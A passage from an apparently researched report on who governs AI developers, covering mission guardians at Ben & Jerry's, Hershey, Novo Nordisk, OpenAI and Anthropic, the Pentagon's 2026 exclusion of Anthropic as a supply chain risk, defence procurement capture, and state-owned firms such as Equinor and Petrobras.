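The directors sued Unilever the following month and settled in December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose with its consent. It later promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers or otherwise support them. The board got commitments worth about $25 million but not the withdrawal it had wanted.

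Even those commitments led to disputes. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choice of charities, and an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that its refusal was reasonable. The directors sued again that November, alleging that Unilever had withheld payments and blocked Ben & Jerry's from speaking about Gaza. They later alleged that Unilever had also suppressed criticism of Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company.

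In December 2025 Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, Magnum. A new nine-year term limit in Ben & Jerry's bylaws applied retroactively and disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board.

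A board that elects its own members has no obvious way to restart once all of them have left. In August 2026 Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. Cohen objected that the company had appointed them improperly, but a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

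On 21 August, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. The judge read the merger agreement as giving the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments on their own behalf. Magnum has since accused Mittal of breaching her duties and of steering about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Her lawyers call the counterclaims intimidation, and Mittal has filed a separate defamation suit.

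The Ben & Jerry's Foundation may not survive the dispute. It used to receive about $5 million a year from the company, but Unilever stopped the payments in 2025, saying that the trustees had resisted an audit. The foundation will suspend its work on 31 December 2026 unless it wins its own legal challenge, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). In July, Magnum told the trade press that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*), but in August it signalled that it would replace the foundation.

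In spring 2025, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) found that the board's formal control had been "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the mission far better than contractual promises had. Within a year, the owner had emptied the board by rewriting the conditions for serving on it. The directors could appoint and remove one another, but they could not stop the owner from making this change. The court has since found that they cannot enforce the merger agreement in the company's name.

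### Guardians who do too little or too much

Critics usually worry that mission guardians will be weak. Guardians earn nothing by resisting investors, founders and staff who own shares, so the mission gradually gives way to profit. Fried and Reiter accept that danger but add that a guardian who answers to no one can also go too far. Nobody can replace a guardian whose judgement is poor, and a mission as broad as benefiting society provides no measure of success for rewarding a good one.

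They use "double trouble" for the worst outcome, in which guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. They find it at Ben & Jerry's, where the ice cream stayed on sale permanently, and at OpenAI, where most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman lost their seats instead. In their view, investors can tolerate costly guardians who achieve their mission, because they accepted that bargain, but nobody gains when guardians defeat the mission.

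Fried and Reiter therefore favour a supermajority override like the one Anthropic's lawyers wrote into its trust. Guardians who know that a large majority of shareholders can dismiss them should avoid extreme decisions while still pushing the company towards its mission. Fried and Reiter expect shareholders would not use the override if humanity really were in danger, partly because they would fear public criticism and government intervention.

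They acknowledge that the override makes guardians more cautious about confronting investors, and so more likely to do too little. It also relies on shareholders to recognise a real danger. Shareholders could easily mistake a justified delay for an unreasonable one if the evidence were strange behaviour in a model they had never seen. At Anthropic, the founders and employees, not outside investors, now seem best placed to use the override.

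Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. He does not say which side hired him. Readers can check the main events because much of the paper's account relies on public court filings, but its judgements of the Ben & Jerry's directors warrant some caution.

### How much three companies can prove

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if these were a random sample, two failures out of three would give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99% for the true failure rate.

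The verdict also depends on when the judgment is made. In 2019, Ben & Jerry's would have looked like a success, with a factory saved and no public quarrel in nearly two decades. OpenAI's investors came close to disaster in November 2023 but have since become much richer, so the board endangered them more than it harmed them. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would be safer today if the board had not fired Altman.

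The Ben & Jerry's directors may not have failed by their own standards. Fried and Reiter concede that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. The directors had also promoted many other causes for two decades, and one defeat does not undo that work.

Fried and Reiter leave Bosch, Patagonia and Mozilla out of their comparison because mission bodies control these companies and they have no outside investors. They also exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk, which do have outside investors, because their controllers need the companies to make money. The distinction is reasonable, but it removes the best-known successes and leaves the companies where conflict was most likely.

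### Hershey and the sale that Pennsylvania stopped

Milton Hershey and his wife founded a school for orphaned boys in 1909, and he later gave its trust his shares in the chocolate company. The school now educates poor children of both sexes. Its trust has roughly 80% of the votes at Hershey and can choose every director. The trustees appoint their own successors, as Anthropic's do. But their duty is to fund the school, so they normally want what other shareholders want.

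In 2002 this duty led the trustees to try to sell the company, because more than half of the trust's money was in Hershey shares and a prudent trustee spreads risk. The state attorney general's office had encouraged them to diversify. When news of the plan broke in July, the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30.

Residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, which had grown up around the factory, protested. Attorney General Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to block the sale, arguing that it would harm the community. The county's Orphans' Court, which supervises charitable trusts, issued a temporary injunction in September, and an appeals court upheld it. The trustees rejected a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum company Wrigley that month and abandoned the sale. Pennsylvania then passed a law that made such sales harder.

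The share price fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned the sale. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff compared the price's movements with what the wider market would predict. They calculated that blocking the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth, including roughly $850 million belonging to the trust. By their estimate, the official responsible for protecting the school's money had left the school poorer in order to please voters.

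Their method measures only shareholders' losses, so it leaves out the jobs and community life that the townspeople were trying to keep. Hershey's shares later rose to several times the price Wrigley had offered, although the trust's money would have grown elsewhere too. But the trust existed to help poor children, most of whom had no vote in the governor's race, and the interests of a well-organised town prevailed over theirs.

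State attorneys general also enforce OpenAI's promises to humanity. They can stop trustees when nobody else can, as one did at Hershey within weeks. They can also steer a charity towards the interests of local voters, as California's did, more mildly, over OpenAI's headquarters.

### Novo Nordisk and its foundation

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77% of its votes. Each of its shares carries ten times as many votes as a listed share, and the foundation's rules require it to keep control. The foundation aims to give the company a stable basis and to fund medical research, hospitals, and scientific and humanitarian work. The company's dividends pay for that work, so the foundation has good reason to want the company to do well.

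The foundation normally left Novo Nordisk's board to govern the company. That changed in 2025, when the company was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. In May the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, began attending board meetings as an observer.

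In October the foundation and the board disagreed over how many directors to replace. The board wanted to add some new skills and preserve continuity, while the foundation wanted a broader change. The company's chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced that they would step down. On 14 November shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, with Sørensen as chair. The other investors owned 72% of the capital but could not have blocked the election of these candidates.

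These events support Fried and Reiter in one respect, because the foundation intervened to rescue the business, not to make it sacrifice profit. They also show that a determined foundation can act much faster than Anthropic's trustees have in filling their seats.

The foundation has no owners, but the Danish Business Authority supervises it under a law written for foundations that own companies. Attorneys general do something similar for OpenAI's foundation, but no public regulator supervises Anthropic's trust.

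### Research on foundation-owned companies

Many Danish companies, including Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, have foundation owners. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied these companies for three decades. His *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), which covered the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992, found that those with foundation owners did no worse than the others. Financial theory would predict that they do badly, because no private owner stands to gain from pressing managers to perform.

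Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survived for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. The foundation-owned companies also replaced their managers less often and borrowed less.

Some of that sixfold difference in survival probably reflects which companies ended up with foundations. Founders usually give a foundation a business that is already established and profitable. Researchers can compare companies of similar size in the same industry, but they cannot assign owners at random. A foundation that must keep its shares also protects the company from takeover, and many companies disappear because somebody buys them at a good price.

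Other research compares foundation-owned companies with one another, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen examined 113 such companies in Denmark from 2003 to 2008. Companies performed better when the foundation's board kept more distance from management. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that this distance lets the foundation's directors judge the business as an owner would, instead of defending their own decisions.

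On that measure, Anthropic's trustees, who do not sit on the company's board, rank above the directors of OpenAI's foundation, most of whom also sit on the board of OpenAI's company. Novo Nordisk's foundation became somewhat less separate from the company when its chair took over the company's board. But Hansmann and Thomsen measured economic performance, and a foundation could judge profits well and still miss a safety problem.

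### The delay test

An AI developer with Ben & Jerry's merger terms would probably release a model on schedule even if its independent directors thought it was unsafe. The directors could object that the release would damage the mission and the brand, but the owner's chief executive would call the launch an operational matter and would control the staff who carried it out. A lawsuit could also take too long, since a safety team needs an answer before launch and the case Ben & Jerry's directors filed in November 2024 was still running in September 2026.

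Hershey's trustees would have to judge a six-month delay by its effect on the school. They could accept losing $4 billion in revenue if an early release might lead to ruinous lawsuits or a collapse in sales. If the likely victims were strangers who could never make the company pay, the trustees' duty would give them little reason to wait.

A foundation like Novo Nordisk's could protect a cautious board from all other shareholders and could replace a reckless one within weeks. But Novo Nordisk's record cannot show whether its foundation would sacrifice profit for safety if it didn't have to. Drug regulators forbid the company and its rivals to sell a new medicine until trials have proved it safe and effective, so the foundation has never had to be the public's last safeguard against a profitable but unsafe product.

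### What carries over to AI

When Ben & Jerry's directors refused to renew a licence, Unilever, the company's owner, got around their veto by transferring the licensed business to the licensee. An AI company could likewise get around a veto by transferring a model to a partner that no guardian oversees. Anthropic's trustees are entitled to notice of such a transfer, but notice alone would not have let Ben & Jerry's board stop Unilever.

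A guardian also needs money that the company cannot cut off. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation faces closure because it relied on the company for its income. OpenAI's foundation can eventually draw on its own stake in OpenAI, while Anthropic's trust relies on Anthropic to cover its expenses.

Competition makes the AI case different. If Ben & Jerry's gives up a market and another ice cream maker takes its place, the world is no more dangerous. If an AI developer holds back a dangerous model and a less careful rival releases a similar one, the public may gain little. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians at one or two companies can do only limited good unless the whole industry has them. Holding the model back could still be worthwhile if the rival is months behind or if testing reveals a flaw that others can fix. The stakes are also higher in AI, because a developer may be unable to undo the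 harm from a model it released too soon, while a company can resume selling ice cream after a mistaken boycott.

The largest difference between these companies and frontier AI developers is the developers' need for outside capital. Hershey and Novo Nordisk were profitable and could pay for most of their growth from earnings, so their controllers seldom needed investors' permission to stay in control. Anthropic and OpenAI need investors' money for computing power, and OpenAI has already given up its cap on investors' profits. Even if a guardian's legal position is secure, investors may refuse to fund the next data centre until the guardian gives up some of its powers.

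Fried expects this pressure to continue at OpenAI. He told Gioino that if the company's structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, two of the senior figures who left OpenAI to found their own AI companies, did not give those companies mission guardians.

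## Defence contracts: when the state is the customer

A government can direct a private AI developer without owning shares in it or choosing its directors. As a customer, it decides what its contracts permit, which companies may handle secret work and which suppliers to exclude. The American government can also force companies to fill its orders. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the department excluded it.

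### How a customer governs its supplier

A software contract can restrict the buyer as well as the seller. Anthropic let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could select and attack a target without a human decision. The contract was the only barrier to these uses because, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

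Classified work also requires a security clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months to obtain. American courts seldom review the government's reasons for refusing or withdrawing a clearance, so a company with a lot of classified work has good reason to avoid quarrels with officials.

Two laws let the department exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". Section 3252 of the military procurement code arose from concern in Congress in 2010 that foreign-made technology had exposed military systems to attack. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or otherwise "manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Before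 using either law, the head of the department must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. Donald Trump invoked it in 2020 to have General Motors make ventilators. In 2023, Joe Biden used the act's information-gathering powers in an executive order that required AI developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the executive order in 2025.

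The act is less useful for rewriting a contract. Federal regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item ordered. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were regular terms, and that a version of Claude without them was an item it did not supply.

### Anthropic's refusal and the department's response

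American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

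Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each ban. He told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be an abuse. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

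On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract to buy AI. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because using the Act would imply that the department could not do without a company he was also threatening to label too dangerous to use.

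Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, an under secretary, had written the day before. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a particular operation. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, that operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are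 very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 act to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her, and on 27 August she ruled against the government. The Washington court declined in April to suspend the other designation, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It ruled for the department on 25 September by two votes to one.

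| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Whether Anthropic is a supply chain risk | No, because nothing suggested it would sabotage its models | Yes, because it shapes what Claude will do, whatever its motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
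| Result | The government may not enforce the designation, the agency-wide ban or the ban on contractors' dealings | The department may exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work |

The two courts interpreted different definitions, and the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court answered that Anthropic trains each new version and that the department could not keep using old ones indefinitely. The majority said the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

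That reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every large language model, and every developer decides through training what its models will refuse to do.

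The courts disagree about the government's motive. The refusal clearly started the dispute, as the appeals court said. But a buyer who cannot agree terms normally buys from someone else, and Lin observed that the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, the haste of the memorandum and Michael's email are stronger evidence of punishment than of fear. Lin reviewed all of those measures, while the appeals court reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 act.

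The exclusion therefore stands, and the department can keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In September, officials planned to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. On that day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

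### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It too allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI published a clause that forbids the department to let the model direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, it added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would keep its own safety software running around the model. Amodei dismissed that protection as "safety theater" in a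 memo to his staff that later leaked, though he was hardly a neutral judge of a rival's deal.

The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to let its models be used for "any lawful government purpose". The contract stated that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no veto over lawful operations.

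On paper, three of the four developers objected to similar uses, while xAI set no known limits of its own. The limits differ in who can change them. Anthropic's bans applied even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI's clause on weapons depends partly on department policy, which the department can rewrite without asking OpenAI or Congress.

### Who should decide

The department's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can cut a budget or change the law, but neither citizens nor Anthropic's public shareholders can vote out Amodei. Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Anthropic accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

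Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a ban. In practice, a commander cannot plan around an answer the supplier has not yet given. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, also wrote the only outside brief that supported the department in the appeals court. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google.

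Anthropic's supporters reply that declining to sell something is different from commanding an army. The department could have let the contract lapse, but it turned to a law that Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls rarely used. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. The government can then use purchasing to command suppliers, because a supplier that refuses loses far more than the sale.

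Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties made a similar argument in a legal brief that Vincent reported on in October. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome are already advising other contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

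The democratic argument is strong enough to justify ending a contract, but it is a weaker defence of the exclusion, because Congress wrote the supply chain laws and may not have meant them to be used this way. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the legislative history points to different threats from those the majority drew from dictionary definitions. If Congress wants to decide when AI may be used to kill or to watch Americans, it can pass a law that binds both the department and its suppliers.

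### Private managers of nuclear weapons laboratories

For decades, the United States has let private organisations run some of its most dangerous research. The government owns the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia, but contractors manage them and employ the staff. A subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia, and Triad, a partnership of Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M University, has run Los Alamos since 2018. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, sets the contractors' tasks, grades their performance every year and pays them a fee that depends partly on the grade.

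This gives the state much more control than it has over Anthropic or OpenAI. The state owns the buildings and the weapons designs, and it can replace the manager without losing the laboratory. Even so, the work has not always been safe. In 2011 technicians at Los Alamos lined up eight plutonium rods for a photograph, close enough together to risk a nuclear chain reaction. In 2013 the laboratory's director halted work at the plutonium facility because of wider safety weaknesses, and some of that work did not resume for years.

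In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste that Los Alamos had packed with an unsuitable cat litter burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, which then closed for almost three years. The government penalised the contractor that ran Los Alamos only after the accident, cutting its fee for that year by about 90%, to roughly $6 million, and later putting the contract out to tender.

Congress created an independent inspectorate, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, in 1988. The board can inspect the laboratories and publish recommendations, but it cannot order a halt. In 2018 the Energy Department issued rules that restricted the board's access to information and staff, and the following year Congress strengthened the board's access rights. An AI inspectorate would need similar help from a legislature if the department it inspected also wanted the technology quickly.

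The contractors have tried to influence their overseers too. In 2015 Lockheed Martin's subsidiary, which then ran Sandia, paid about $4.8 million to settle allegations that it had used public money to lobby for a no-bid extension of its contract.

### Capture in defence procurement

Officials who buy weapons for the government often go on to work for arms companies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that 14 large contractors employed about 1,700 former senior and procurement officials from the Defense Department in 2019. The Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of military spending, found that 26 of the 32 four-star officers who retired between mid-2018 and mid-2023 went to work for the arms industry.

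These numbers show an opportunity for favouritism but don't measure how often it occurs, since contractors also hire people for their expertise. In one clear case, Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, negotiated a job at Boeing while handling its contracts and admitted that she had favoured the company. A court sentenced her to nine months in prison in 2004.

Weak competition also gives suppliers power over the buyer. GAO reported in 2010 that about 31% of all federal contract spending had gone to contracts awarded without competition, and another 13% to contracts that were open to competition but drew only one offer. Northrop Grumman was the only bidder for the Sentinel nuclear missile after Boeing withdrew. In 2024 the Defense Department put the programme's cost at about $141 billion, 81% above its 2020 estimate, but continued it. Much of the increase came from the launch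 sites, so the lack of a rival bidder doesn't explain all of it.

The state also influences its suppliers. In *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*, the economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan (2020) studied the mergers that left a few large defence firms. Competition for contracts fell, but they found no significant rise in the cost of large weapon systems. They suggest that prices stayed down because the government was often the only buyer. Officials can use the same position to demand silence and other concessions from suppliers.

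AI developers depend on the military less than missile makers do. Anthropic's $200 million agreement averaged $25 million a quarter, about 0.15% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, because so many of its other customers also work for the department. In 2025 the US Army also made senior technologists from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir part-time lieutenant colonels. They may give good advice, but they may also come to see the army's needs and their employers' needs as the same.

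### Which part of the state

A developer that accepts "any lawful use" answers to the executive branch, which does not always speak for the rest of the state and can itself be divided. While the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the exclusion after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) took the episode as a sign that the administration was divided.

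Congress needs information to hold the department to account, and section 3252 requires the secretary to notify congressional committees of an exclusion and explain it. Hegseth's letters did not describe what less severe measures he had considered, and Lin found no such explanation in the record. The public learned of the memorandum and the emails mainly because Anthropic could afford to sue. A smaller supplier might have given in, and the dispute would have stayed private.

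Secrecy further weakens accountability to the public. A few members of Congress can examine classified programmes, but neither voters nor the developer can judge a use of AI they don't know about. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He added that such a use would not have broken Anthropic's rules. In Bovens's terms, the department is a forum that can question its suppliers in detail, but the forums that should hold it to account often lack the information to do so.

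### The delay test

Suppose a developer that sells to the department has finished its new model, and its safety team asks for the two-quarter delay that would cost $4 billion. A defence contract gives the department no say in when the model is released. Losing a contract like Anthropic's would add only about $50 million to that cost.

Exclusion is a far greater threat, because the several billion dollars that Anthropic feared losing is comparable to the whole $4 billion. A secretary who wanted the model at once could therefore roughly double the cost of holding it back. Holding back an unfinished product does not obviously "manipulate" anything under the 2018 act, but a company might not risk testing that in court. The president could also try to use the Defense Production Act to get the model first. The developer might then delay the public launch while the military and intelligence agencies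 used a model whose behaviour its safety team could not explain.

The department might also want to wait, because an unpredictable weapon endangers the side that uses it. Its officials and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. But the department can refuse a model only for its own use, and its leaders have shown little sympathy for warnings about wider risks. In September 2026 a top Pentagon official publicly rejected an Anthropic researcher's concerns about AI risk, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

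A different administration could use the same purchasing power to delay releases, by refusing to buy from any developer that released a model before completing agreed safety tests. Developers with large government sales would take that seriously, but one that sold mainly to the public could give up the government's business and release its model before finishing the tests.

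## State-owned companies: Equinor, Petrobras and AI firms with state shareholders

A state-owned enterprise is a company in which a government owns enough to control it. The government can therefore choose the directors, which the Pentagon cannot do at Anthropic or OpenAI. In a democracy, citizens elect a legislature, which supervises the ministry that votes the state's shares. Those votes shape the board, which hires and dismisses the managers. Each body can question the one below it and impose consequences, so in principle the public could hold a state-owned AI developer to account in a way it cannot with Meta.

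Accountability can fail at any point in the chain from voters to managers. Voters judge a government on many matters, and few would switch parties over one company. Legislators may belong to the minister's party. A minister may appoint allies to the board or neglect it, and managers know far more about the business than anyone above them. The oil companies Equinor, in Norway, and Petrobras, in Brazil, have both had such failures, with very different consequences.

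### Norway separates the owner from the regulator

Norway's parliament founded the oil company Statoil, now Equinor, in 1972 and created a separate directorate to regulate the industry and supervise the oilfields. The government made policy, and Statoil competed for business. By the early 1980s Statoil had grown so rich that politicians feared its influence, and from 1985 much of its income from the fields went directly to the state instead. In 2004 a new agency took over safety supervision from the directorate. After a gas blowout on Statoil's Snorre A platform that year, the agency published an investigation that found serious failures throughout the company.

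Equinor, then called Statoil, sold shares to the public in 2001, and the state now owns 67% of the company. The principles Equinor lists for state ownership include equal treatment of shareholders and a rule that the owner makes its decisions at the general meeting. A minister can tell executives what the government expects, but a binding instruction, such as an order to open or close a field, has to be a shareholder resolution, which other investors and the press can see. The Norwegian government began to professionalise its ownership in the late 1990s after "some costly lessons learnt", and governments of different parties have kept the main rules since 2002.

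Another conflict of interest lasted much longer, as the oil ministry held the state's shares while also deciding cases that affected Equinor and its competitors. According to EnergyWatch's *Norwegian state relegates Equinor ownership*, most members of parliament's scrutiny committee criticised this dual role, and the government then moved the shares to another ministry. The trade and industry ministry has held them since 2022.

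A minister who keeps a proper distance from a company may fail to notice that it is in trouble. Equinor lost more than $20 billion in the United States between 2007 and 2019. Norway's Auditor General, who reports to parliament, found only after these losses that the oil ministry had asked for too little information about the company's foreign business and had paid "exaggerated attention" to oil production, according to NewsInEnglish.no.

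The ministry can also choose not to use its power. It expects Equinor to work in line with the goals of the Paris climate agreement. In 2025 shareholders including ACCR, an Australian campaign group, asked Equinor's board to explain how the company's plans to produce more oil and gas fitted that expectation. The ministry voted against the proposal, which won 19% of the other shareholders' votes. It may have thought Equinor's existing reports were sufficient. But with 67% of the shares, it could defeat any resolution, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta. Norwegians who disagreed would have to wait for an election in which Equinor was one issue among many.

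### Petrobras and the Car Wash investigation

The Brazilian government holds just over half of the voting shares in Petrobras. In the 2000s Brazil's presidents needed the support of several parties in Congress, and they let those parties influence appointments at state companies. The Progressive Party backed Paulo Roberto Costa, who ran Petrobras's refining division from 2004 to 2012, and the governing Workers' Party backed Renato Duque, who ran the services division. Construction companies formed a cartel, agreed which of them would win each contract and inflated their prices. They paid part of the excess to Costa, Duque and other executives, and part to the politicians and parties that had secured the executives' jobs.

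In April 2015, Petrobras wrote off 6.2 billion reais, about $2.5 billion, as its estimate of the scheme's cost. It could not trace every bribe, so it wrote off 3% of the value of the cartel members' contracts, based on testimony that they had usually added that much. The company took a further charge of 44.6 billion reais because refineries and other assets were worth less than it had recorded. Neither figure fully measures what the corruption cost, because the larger charge partly reflects falling oil prices and poor planning, and the smaller write-off leaves out any projects that executives approved only because of the bribes.

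Politicians had a chance to intervene earlier, in 2009, when Brazil's federal audit court reported signs of overpricing at several Petrobras projects, including the Abreu e Lima refinery, and Congress voted to freeze their funding. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva vetoed the freeze in January 2010, arguing that it would lead to job losses. Petrobras had first expected the refinery to cost about $2.5 billion, but it eventually cost more than $18 billion. Dilma Rousseff, who succeeded Lula as president, had chaired the Petrobras board from 2003 to 2010 while serving as a minister in the government that was meant to supervise the board. No court has found that she took part in the scheme.

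People outside this chain exposed the corruption. In 2014 police investigating money launderers who used a petrol station in Brasília found a payment to Costa, and the inquiry, called Operation Car Wash, spread from there. Petrobras's auditor refused to approve its accounts that autumn. American investors sued and won a settlement of $2.95 billion in 2018. The investigation was also flawed. Brazil's Supreme Court later annulled Lula's convictions and found that the judge who had first convicted him was biased.

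In 2016 Brazil's Congress barred ministers, party leaders and recent campaign workers from the boards of state companies. A Supreme Court judge suspended part of the ban in 2023, and the full court restored it in 2024 but let people appointed in the meantime stay. The law did not stop President Jair Bolsonaro and his successor, Lula, from forcing out a total of four Petrobras chief executives between 2021 and 2024, mostly after disputes over fuel prices or dividends.

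### What research on state ownership has found

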